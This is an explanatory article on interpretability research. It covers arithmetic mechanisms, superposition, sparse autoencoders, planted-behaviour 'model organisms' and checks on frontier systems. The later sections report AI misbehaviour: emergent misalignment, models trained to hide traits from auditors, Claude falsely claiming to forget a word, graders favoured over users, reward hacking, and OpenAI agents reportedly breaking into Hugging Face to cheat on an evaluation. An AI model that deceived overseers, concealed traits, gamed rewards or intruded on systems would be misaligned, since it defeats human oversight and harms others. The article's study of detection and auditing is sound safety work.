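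Nikankin and colleagues' account is largely compatible with the helix, because both can describe the same neuron's activity. For example, a neuron whose activity follows cos(2π(a − 6)/10) peaks when a is 6, 16, 26 and so on. Nikankin and colleagues would describe it as detecting numbers that end in 6, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the helix's period-10 circle.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the neurons work together to perform an organised calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that they largely do in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The paper identified 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the MLP of layer 18, that fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs sum to a vector that points to the remainder when the correct answer is divided by the group's period.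 For 18 + 4, the period-5 and period-10 groups both point to 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 or 10. Disabling all 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas disabling all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%.

The phrase "bag of heuristics" therefore understates how well these neurons work together, at least for addition. But calling the mechanism a "clock" goes beyond what anyone has shown, and the heuristics account covers operations that the other accounts hardly explain. For each of the four operations Nikankin and colleagues studied, roughly 45% of the important neurons were unique to that operation, so we can't assume that an explanation of addition also explains the other three.

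### Six months after August

Months, weekdays and hours wrap around, so questions about them are the closest thing in ordinary language to the toy model's task. Llama 3.1 8B also represents months as a circle. If it adds the way the toy model does, it should answer "What month is six months after August?" by rotating halfway around that circle.

Feucht and colleagues found that the model instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same neurons as for ordinary addition, and then converts 14 into February. When they transferred the relevant part of the activations from the prompt "6+8=" to a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The reverse transfer, from the question about August to an unrelated sum, made it output 14, or sometimes 114.

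Most tellingly, the transferred activations distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. A calculation on a 12-month circle would have represented them identically. The circular arrangement of the answer became reliably detectable only in layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18. Llama also could not do explicit modular arithmetic with moduli of 7, 12 or 24, the task on which small transformers had learned to use circles.

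Llama and the toy model clearly share a representation but not an algorithm. Someone who had found only the circle of months in Llama would have wrongly concluded that it adds the way the toy model does. However, Feucht and colleagues tested only one model and caution that others may work differently. They also haven't explained how Llama turns 14 into February.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic does not publish the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its own researchers can examine the model directly. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online interpretability journal, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how features inside Claude influence one another as it adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths:

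- **Rough size.** Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together give the right answer. GPT-2-XL splits addition in much the same way, using slow waves for size and fast waves for the remainder. This similarity makes it more likely that other language models do the same, but these are only two examples, and researchers studied them with different methods.

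Lindsey and colleagues compare the last-digit feature to an entry in a memorised addition table. This sounds different from rotating a point around a circle, but the difference may partly come from their tools, which break activity down into features that are rarely active. These tools could split a smooth calculation on a period-10 circle into separate entries for each pair of digits.

The same feature is active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In one citation, Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A toy model trained only on addition problems could not have shown this reuse, because it never has to work out that a text calls for addition.

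Claude's own explanation did not help the researchers find the mechanism. When they asked how Claude had reached 95, it described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the features behind the answer were the same as before, with no sign of that procedure.

### How well did the toy model predict?

| What the toy model suggests | What researchers found in language models |
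|---|---|
| Networks represent numbers with periodic patterns | Confirmed in many models from several developers |
| Several periods together single out one answer | Confirmed, with help from an estimate of rough size |
| The periods have no special meaning | Wrong: they are mostly divisors or multiples of 10 |
| A network adds months on a 12-month circle | Wrong in Llama 3.1 8B |
| One algorithm does the whole task | Wrong: rough size and last digit take different paths |
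| Trigonometric identities combine the inputs | Not established |

The main successful prediction from the toy model was that language models would represent numbers periodically, but it may have been right for the wrong reason. The toy model learned circles because its task was cyclic, while language models seem to learn them because decimal numbers repeat in text. When Zhou and colleagues kept the addition task but removed the text from training, the high-frequency waves disappeared. A researcher who understood this in advance would also have predicted the periods of 2, 5 and 10 from how people write numbers. The toy model was never a reliable guide to the number of circles, which varies even among toy models. McCracken and colleagues cite earlier work in which one-layer transformers used three to eight frequencies and simple networks without attention used about half as many as there are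 numbers.

The toy model also couldn't predict how large models carry a digit from one token to the next, because it had one token for each number and never had to do this. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes research in which mistakes in ten-digit additions tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. It also cites a finding more closely related to the toy model, that an answer is more likely to be right when the model's representation of it is closer to a clean sine wave.

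The detailed studies of GPT-2-XL, GPT-J, Pythia, Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku all concern sums that the model completes without writing out steps. A reasoning model can write down each column and carry, and many deployed systems can run a program instead. If a reasoning model adds two 40-digit numbers by writing out the columns, the toy model's equations could at most describe how it adds each pair of digits.

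## Does the toy model of superposition describe large models?

The toy model of addition covers one task, while another toy model, from Anthropic, is about how networks store features of every kind. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so it has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, yet the model has to distinguish about 50,000 tokens and many concepts. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. It would also explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that very small networks use superposition, and worked out when they do.

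### Five features in two dimensions

The toy network receives a list of n numbers, x, each giving the strength of one feature. It compresses them into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stands for one feature. Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ:

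L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Each feature is absent (zero) with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

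As an example of the pentagon, suppose features A to E have directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart, and every offset is −0.31.

| Feature | Wᵀh when only A is present | Output | Wᵀh when A and C are present | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only A is present, the network recovers A too weakly, and training compensates by lengthening the vectors. When A and C are both present, their sum points along B, which lies between them, so the output contains only B even though B is absent from the input.

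Sparsity determines how often features coincide and cause such errors. Two or more features coincide in about 8% of inputs if each is present 10% of the time, and in 81% if each is present half the time. The ReLU also matters, because it removes negative interference without adding to the loss. In a model with no ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never lowers the loss.

### Assumptions and predictions

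The main experiments made four assumptions:

- Each feature is a single direction, and features combine by addition.
- Features are sparse, and the researchers set their sparsity and importance.
- Features occur independently of one another.
- The network only has to reproduce its input.

Elhage and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in further experiments. For instance, one network learned to compute the absolute values of 100 sparse features with 40 neurons.

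The toy model predicts that real networks will store more features than they have dimensions, and that rarer features will share dimensions more. It also predicts that one layer can contain both neurons that respond to a single feature and neurons that respond to several. Finally, it predicts that features will form regular geometric shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons, and will jump abruptly from one arrangement to another as sparsity changes.

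Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons would probably carry over to large models. They were much less sure of the geometry, some of which seemed "too elegant to be true".

### Do real networks store features this way?

Neurons that respond to several things are weak evidence that the toy model describes large models. They were known before the toy model, which was partly meant to explain them, and they can arise without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives the example of a network with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations that each call for a different next token. The average loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron responds to only one situation and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it responds to two, so training favours responding to two even though no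 features overlap.

Tokens are better evidence, because researchers know what they are and can read their vectors directly from the model's final layer. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured these vectors in four families of open models and concluded that the vectors are strongly superposed. It also used a version of the toy model to predict how loss falls as a network's width, m, increases.

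If superposition is weak, the network ignores all but the most frequent features, and the loss depends on how often the ignored ones turn up. The prediction then varies with the data. If superposition is strong, the network represents every feature and the loss comes from their overlaps:

1. When ν directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))].
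2. If ν is much larger than m, this is close to 1/√m. Many directions can have overlaps of about this size.
3. The error that one feature causes in another is proportional to their overlap, and the loss squares it. The loss is therefore proportional to 1/m.

Doubling the width should halve this part of the loss, unless a few features are far more common than the rest. To test this, Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, to

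L = C/m^α + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on model size. The prediction is that α = 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for the Chinchilla models, Liu and colleagues inferred a value of 0.88 ± 0.06. At 0.91, doubling the width leaves 53% of the size-dependent loss instead of the predicted 50%.

That is unusually close for a prediction from a toy model. One reason may be that the prediction depends on little besides the geometry of many directions in a space with a limited number of dimensions. The average squared overlap between token vectors also fell roughly as 1/m, but this is less impressive because random directions would give the same result.

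The fit doesn't show that superposition alone causes the fall in loss. Wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers' processing must contribute to the loss. Their explanation works if that contribution shrinks at a similar rate, which they did not measure. The prediction is least secure for frontier systems, because they expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers seem to have added layers more than width.

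The evidence is less direct for concepts than for tokens, because nobody has a list of the concepts a model represents. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Sparse autoencoders try to recover that list. They take on the toy model's problem in reverse: given the compressed activations, find the sparse features that produced them. An autoencoder approximates a vector of activations, a, as

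â = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength, which is never negative. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Each dᵢ is scaled to length 1. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They extracted sets of between 512 and 131,072 features, studied a set of 4,096 in detail, and argued that its typical feature was interpretable.

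Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained autoencoders with about one million, four million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Another responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary prose. When they strengthened this feature, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have given without the bug.

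The method therefore also worked on the larger model, but it found different features. The features in the one-layer model reflected much shallower knowledge, such as which nouns are likely in a text about biology.

These results are weaker evidence for superposition than the count of 34 million features makes them seem, because the researchers chose that number and about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Finding features that are easy to describe is not enough evidence either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared trained Pythia models with versions whose parameters were random, and in many settings autoencoders scored about as well on the random versions. The experiments that changed Claude's behaviour are better evidence, because they show that the model uses at least some of the directions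 in the way their descriptions imply.

### Clusters and circles instead of pentagons

Researchers have found little sign of the toy model's regular shapes in language models. Related features tend to cluster together instead. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the features nearest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco landmarks.

One cause is that real features do not occur independently. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained much the same toy network to record which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so overlap between the two words' directions can help the network instead of adding noise. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters weakened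 with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. The months of the year formed a circle.

Elhage and colleagues had partly anticipated this. In their experiments, features that occurred together took separate dimensions if there was room and otherwise lay side by side. The regular shapes therefore came from assuming that features occur independently, and a toy model with more realistic data is a better guide to the geometry of large models.

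Prieto and colleagues also found the circle of months in the word counts, before any network had processed them. A circle in a language model may therefore reflect which words appear together and need not be part of a calculation. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months but cannot answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". It presents evidence that other models, including a version of Llama, do use their circles to answer such questions. However, the later experiments on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that it uses ordinary addition.

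Circles and other curves conflict with the more basic assumption that each feature is a single direction. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how many characters it has written on a line so that it can break the line at the right place. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) found that the model represents this count as a position along a curve. Sparse features each cover part of the curve, so a researcher who looked only at the list of features could mistake one continuous quantity for several separate concepts. But curves can share dimensions just as single directions can, so they do not refute superposition.

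### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

The features an autoencoder finds depend on its size. Templeton and colleagues' smallest autoencoder had one San Francisco feature, the next had two in its place, and the largest had 11. This is called feature splitting, and it leaves open which set of features, if any, matches the units the model itself uses.

Claude could name every London borough, but the largest list of features that Templeton and colleagues found covered only about 60% of them. If N features in a list were ever active, a concept was likely to have its own feature when it appeared in the training text more than about once per N words, so a concept that appears once in a billion words would need a list with about a billion such features. The researchers thought that finding all of Claude's features this way would take much more computation than training Claude had.

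A feature can also stay inactive on some inputs that it seems to cover. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". Training penalizes activating two features more than activating one, so the "lion" feature may come to include the first-letter information, and the L feature then stays inactive on "lion". *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this effect, called feature absorption, in Google DeepMind's autoencoders for its Gemma models. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders, so making them larger does not solve the problem. A monitor that relied on such a feature would miss cases without any obvious sign of failure.

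These problems could mean that the theory of superposition is wrong or that autoencoders are bad at recovering superposed features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the second explanation on artificial data built from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Autoencoders can therefore fail even when the true features exist, so their failures on language models are weak evidence against superposition.

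Practical tests of sparse autoencoders were also disappointing. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt not used in training the detector. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of a model's activations. As a result, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared autoencoders with simple methods on many classification datasets. The autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to the simple methods brought no consistent improvement.

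Probes have an advantage in these comparisons because the researchers already have labelled examples of the concept they are looking for. Autoencoders can find concepts that nobody thought to label. In one of Templeton and colleagues' experiments, Claude falsely agreed to forget a word, and the researchers noticed that a feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. Strengthening that feature made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), recommend using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones.

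### The method in 2026

Researchers are still working on sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind released its large Gemma Scope 2 collection after its own team got negative results, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a new paper arguing that autoencoders can beat simple baselines after all. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the researchers behind the 2025 classification study, says it is reasonable to keep working on better versions, but distinguishes this from believing that the current ones work well.

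Much of the current work tries to make autoencoders less dependent on their random seed. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls consistent results across training runs a "bare minimum" requirement, given that people already use these tools to steer and oversee models.

The original toy model now also serves as a test for new methods, because its features are known. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to test a technique that breaks down a network's parameters instead of its activations. A method that fails on the toy model is unlikely to work on Claude, but success on the toy model is limited evidence that a method will work on Claude, since the features in that test are single directions and the network only reproduces its input.

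## Are models trained to misbehave good stand-ins for models that misbehave on their own?

Researchers who want to study a deceptive or disloyal language model seldom have a natural example. Faults that arise in ordinary training can be rare or subtle, and nobody can be sure of having found them all. Safety researchers therefore make planted-behaviour models, usually by fine-tuning an existing model (training it a little further) to misbehave. Because they know what they planted, they can check whether a tool for inspecting models finds it.

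### Three tests of an induced disease

In 1984 the psychologist Paul Willner proposed judging animal models of depression by three kinds of validity, which researchers have since applied to many other conditions:

- Face validity: does the animal's condition look like the human one?
- Construct validity: does it arise from the same cause?
- Predictive validity: does what happens in the animal predict what happens in people, for instance when both receive a drug?

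An animal model can resemble a human disease in some ways but not others. For example, the SOD1 mice used to test ALS drugs have a disease that looks like human ALS, but few patients' ALS has the same cause.

Face validity is the easiest of the three to achieve in a language model, because researchers can train for it directly. Construct validity is harder, since developers don't normally train their products on thousands of examples of a single fault. Predictive validity depends on what the model is for. When researchers test an interpretability tool, the planted trait should be about as hard to find as a natural one, even if the model is unrealistic in other ways.

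### What each type can show

In *Three types of model organism*, Francis Rhys Ward sorts these models by their purpose.

| Type | Purpose | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | To make a safety method's job as hard as possible | That the method works on real cases, if they are easier | How likely such a model is to arise |
| Natural | To see whether realistic training can cause a fault | That a plausible change to training causes it | How often developers' actual training causes it |
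| Constructed | To create the feared system and study it | How a model with the trait can behave | That a model which acquired the trait on its own would behave alike |

Commenters on the post questioned the distinction between worst-case and constructed models, since researchers train both directly for a trait. The reply was that a worst-case model need not be realistic, while a constructed model should behave like the real thing but need not be difficult to deal with. Ward recommends building constructed models in several independent ways and placing more trust in behaviour they all share. Robustness analysis in biology uses the same reasoning.

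Another proposal is to reserve "model organism" for models that went through ordinary training, such as Google's Gemma family. Models that skipped part of their training would be called "knockouts", after animals with a disabled gene, and models with a planted trait would be called "trait models". This would be closer to usage in biology, where the laboratory mouse is the model organism and a mouse with an induced cancer is a disease model.

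### Emergent misalignment from small models to large ones

The best-studied natural type is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

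It is unclear how much we can learn about this effect from small models. Betley and colleagues found it nearly absent in weaker models and present in about 50% of answers from GPT-4.1. But they also cite Turner and colleagues, who produced it in Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, at rates of up to 40%, by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations.

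In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) revisited insecure code by training 12 open models on it, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They trained each model with two seeds and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Across the open models and GPT-4o, the correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67. They also describe an earlier study of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, but the trend was not statistically significant.

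The training data probably explains much of this disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which Qwen3-32B showed emergent misalignment at a rate of about 42% after training on medical data but none after training on insecure code. Experiments on small models have shown that the effect can happen, but the rate in one small model is a poor estimate of the rate in a larger model, or even in the same model trained on different data.

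Two models that misbehave at the same rate can also misbehave in different ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Models with nearly the same overall score often had different profiles across the eight behaviours. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset with only one seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but a matching overall score is still weak evidence of face validity.

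Some findings about models trained to misbehave may really be about their training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few examples of good behaviour had at first seemed enough to undo the misalignment. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Traces of narrow training

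Planting a trait can also leave traces inside a model that a natural trait might not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models with planted behaviours, built from seven ordinary models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Some were trained to treat false claims as true, some showed emergent misalignment, some concealed a secret word, and one had a preference for cats.

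The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. They subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens and averaged the results. They then looked at which words this average difference favoured, and added an amplified copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. With this addition, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

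An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict the examples better by representing baking whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the difference with the original model's. All three models they tested then predicted their fine-tuning data worse, and two predicted ordinary text better.

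Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A tool that succeeds on narrowly trained models may therefore be detecting signs of narrow training that would be absent if a fault came from ordinary training. The researchers recommend mixing unrelated data into the narrow training set. Adding just one unrelated example for every ten about the trait weakened the traces considerably, although in one of the three models it also weakened the planted belief.

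### The Model Organism Lottery

If a trait is easier to find only because it is stronger, the remedy is to compare traits of equal strength. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) did this with 61 models of about one billion parameters, based on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The planted traits were three harmless ones: eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in answers about military matters.

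The study used seven training methods. Three fine-tuned a finished model: one on example conversations, one on documents that conveyed the trait indirectly, and one on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Three more were the same methods with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, the "integrated" method, reran the preference-training stage of OLMo's original training with some examples altered or added. These made up less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 examples in that stage. This method was meant to imitate a trait that a model picks up during ordinary development.

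The researchers adjusted the amount of training until models with the same trait showed it about equally often. They then applied four interpretability methods, in each case comparing the model with a version that lacked the trait:

- Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.
- Steering amplifies the difference between the two models' activations, as Minder and colleagues had done.
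- The logit lens converts activations from inside the network into token probabilities, as if they came from the last layer.
- The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers.

The table gives results for the OLMo models trained to have the submarine habit. The last column is the total probability that the logit lens assigned to words related to the habit at the last layer. Before this training, OLMo mentioned submarines in 20.7% of its answers to military questions.

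| Training method | Military answers that mention submarines | Probability of related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Preference training, mixed data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Preference training, trait data only | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, trait data only | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The model with the strongest habit was the hardest to read, and the values in the last column vary twentyfold although the strength of the habit hardly varies. The integrated models also scored at or near the bottom on all three traits with activation oracles and steering. The one exception was the logit lens result for Italian food.

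Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 distilled variants by training a clean model on the answers of a model with the trait. Teacher and student always had different base models. Activation oracles led to the right trait 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% in their students. The rate was 10.8% for the integrated models, and 6.0% for students whose teachers had received separate preference training. This may be because the material researchers write to plant a trait has an unnatural style that leaves its own mark, whereas a student is trained only on answers in the teacher's usual style. But the trait was comparatively easy to find in students whose teachers had only been told to show it, though some of these students also showed it when they shouldn't have.

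The other results were less consistent. Mixing in unrelated data made the trait harder for activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' advice, perhaps because Minder and colleagues kept the number of trait examples fixed, so mixing could weaken the trait as well as the traces, while Szablewski and colleagues corrected for the trait's strength. The ranking of training methods also changed between traits and between OLMo and Gemma. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but Szablewski and colleagues checked this only for the cake beliefs, which were hard to find anyway.

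The models were small and the traits were harmless, so these percentages probably don't apply to a large model with a dangerous trait. But the study shows that a tool's score on one model with a planted behaviour is weak evidence about its score on another that outwardly behaves the same way. The score is presumably even weaker evidence about a model whose fault arose on its own.

### Does a planted model only have to be harder than the real thing?

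A worst-case model can be a useful test even if it is unrealistic, provided it is harder than any real model for the particular method being tested. A method that works on such a model should also work on real ones. But a model can be harder for one method and easier for another. Training a model never to admit its trait may make the trait harder to detect by questioning than in a natural case, but easier to detect by reading the model's activations.

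*AuditBench*, which Ward lists as a set of worst-case models, illustrates the difficulty. To build it, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, and made one model for each combination, 56 in all. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about that model's behaviour.

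The agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that use the model's activations raised its success rate on the easiest combination from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to admit their behaviours. A researcher with only the easy models would have concluded that these tools help. Szablewski and colleagues point out that AuditBench did not match the strength of the behaviours across models, so part of the gap may come from weaker behaviours in the harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a fault emerges more diffusely.

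If a planted trait is harder to find than a natural one, a tool's success in finding it carries over to the natural case, but its failure means little. The reverse holds if the planted trait is easier to find, and the evidence so far suggests that most planted traits are easier for tools that read activations. Planted-behaviour models therefore give better grounds for doubting these tools than for trusting them. The failures in the Lottery study are especially discouraging because the researchers could compare each model with a version without the trait, which auditors of a frontier system often lack. Without that comparison, the logit lens gave submarine-related words almost zero probability at the last layer in all five models in the table.

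One commenter on Ward's post went further, arguing that planted-behaviour models can show that a failure is possible but can never prove that it is absent. Ward replied that researchers need a good reason to believe their model is harder than the real case.

### A habit that nobody planted

The submarine habit has a close natural counterpart. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later noticed that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage that personality during training tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

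The reward applied only when the personality was switched on, but the habit spread to answers given when it was off. OpenAI thinks reusing models' answers as training data reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 started training before the company had found the cause. The personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had with the personality off.

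All the submarine models behave much like the goblin case, but the integrated and distilled models come closest to it in how the fault arose. The integrated models learned a preference for certain words as a small part of a much larger training stage, and the distilled ones learned from another model's answers. Activation oracles also did worst on these models. The resemblance is only partial, since Szablewski and colleagues chose their trait and planted it on purpose, while the goblins came from a reward intended for something else and built up over several generations of models. Still, if the cause of a habit affects how easily a tool can detect it, tests on models fine-tuned on example conversations would overstate how well the tool finds habits like the goblins.

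OpenAI traced the habit by comparing answers, rewards and training data. The case therefore doesn't test predictive validity, because we don't know whether any of the four interpretability methods would have found the habit.

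## What can be checked in frontier systems themselves?

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had the answers, the rewards and the training data. Developers can study mechanisms in their own models just as directly, by running a frontier system on a prompt, changing one activation and running it again as often as they like. These checks are most useful where frontier systems differ from small models in design or training, because such differences could change a mechanism even if size alone would not.

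### Differences that could change a mechanism

| Difference | Small-model findings most at risk |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Which components do a job, and what happens when researchers ablate them |
| Long contexts | How attention heads choose among earlier tokens |
| Heavy reinforcement learning | How much a mechanism influences behaviour |
| Long written reasoning | Explanations of how a model answers in a single step |
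| Reasoning without writing it down | Limits on what a model can work out silently |
| Awareness of being tested | How often a model misbehaves in tests |

There is little direct evidence about how mixtures of experts and long contexts affect these mechanisms. A mixture of experts sends different tokens through different MLPs, so a finding about "the MLP in layer 18" may hold only for tokens that reach certain experts. GPT-2 small accepts at most 1,024 tokens, while some current systems accept about a million. In a prompt that long, a common token could have thousands of earlier copies, and experiments on short prompts don't show which of them an induction head would use.

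GPT-2 small and Pythia never went through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favour graders' preferences over users' instructions as this training progressed. Models also learn to earn rewards by cheating, which is called reward hacking. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to work out how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal during such cheating, and probes that detect it. A model trained only to predict text has no rewards to hack, so researchers could hardly have found this signal by studying Pythia's training.

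The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 provides some evidence about long written reasoning, since it writes out its reasoning before answering. It is also a mixture of experts. Goodfire's *Under the hood of a reasoning model* reports that sparse autoencoders trained on R1 have features for behaviours such as backtracking, where the model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. Sparse autoencoders therefore work on a model that differs from small models in several of these ways, but these features have no obvious counterpart in a small model that answers without writing out its reasoning.

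Most of the evidence about silent reasoning and awareness of tests comes from inside Anthropic's models.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a model gets from one prompt to one output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, including its addition. A companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread developed the method on an 18-layer model first. The method works as follows:

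1. Researchers train a replacement for the model's MLPs that uses sparse features instead of neurons, about 30 million of them for Haiku. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. They run the original model on a prompt and record its activations. They then correct the replacement wherever it differs from the original, and fix the attention patterns at their original values.
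3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one, discard the features that hardly affect the output, and group similar ones by hand.
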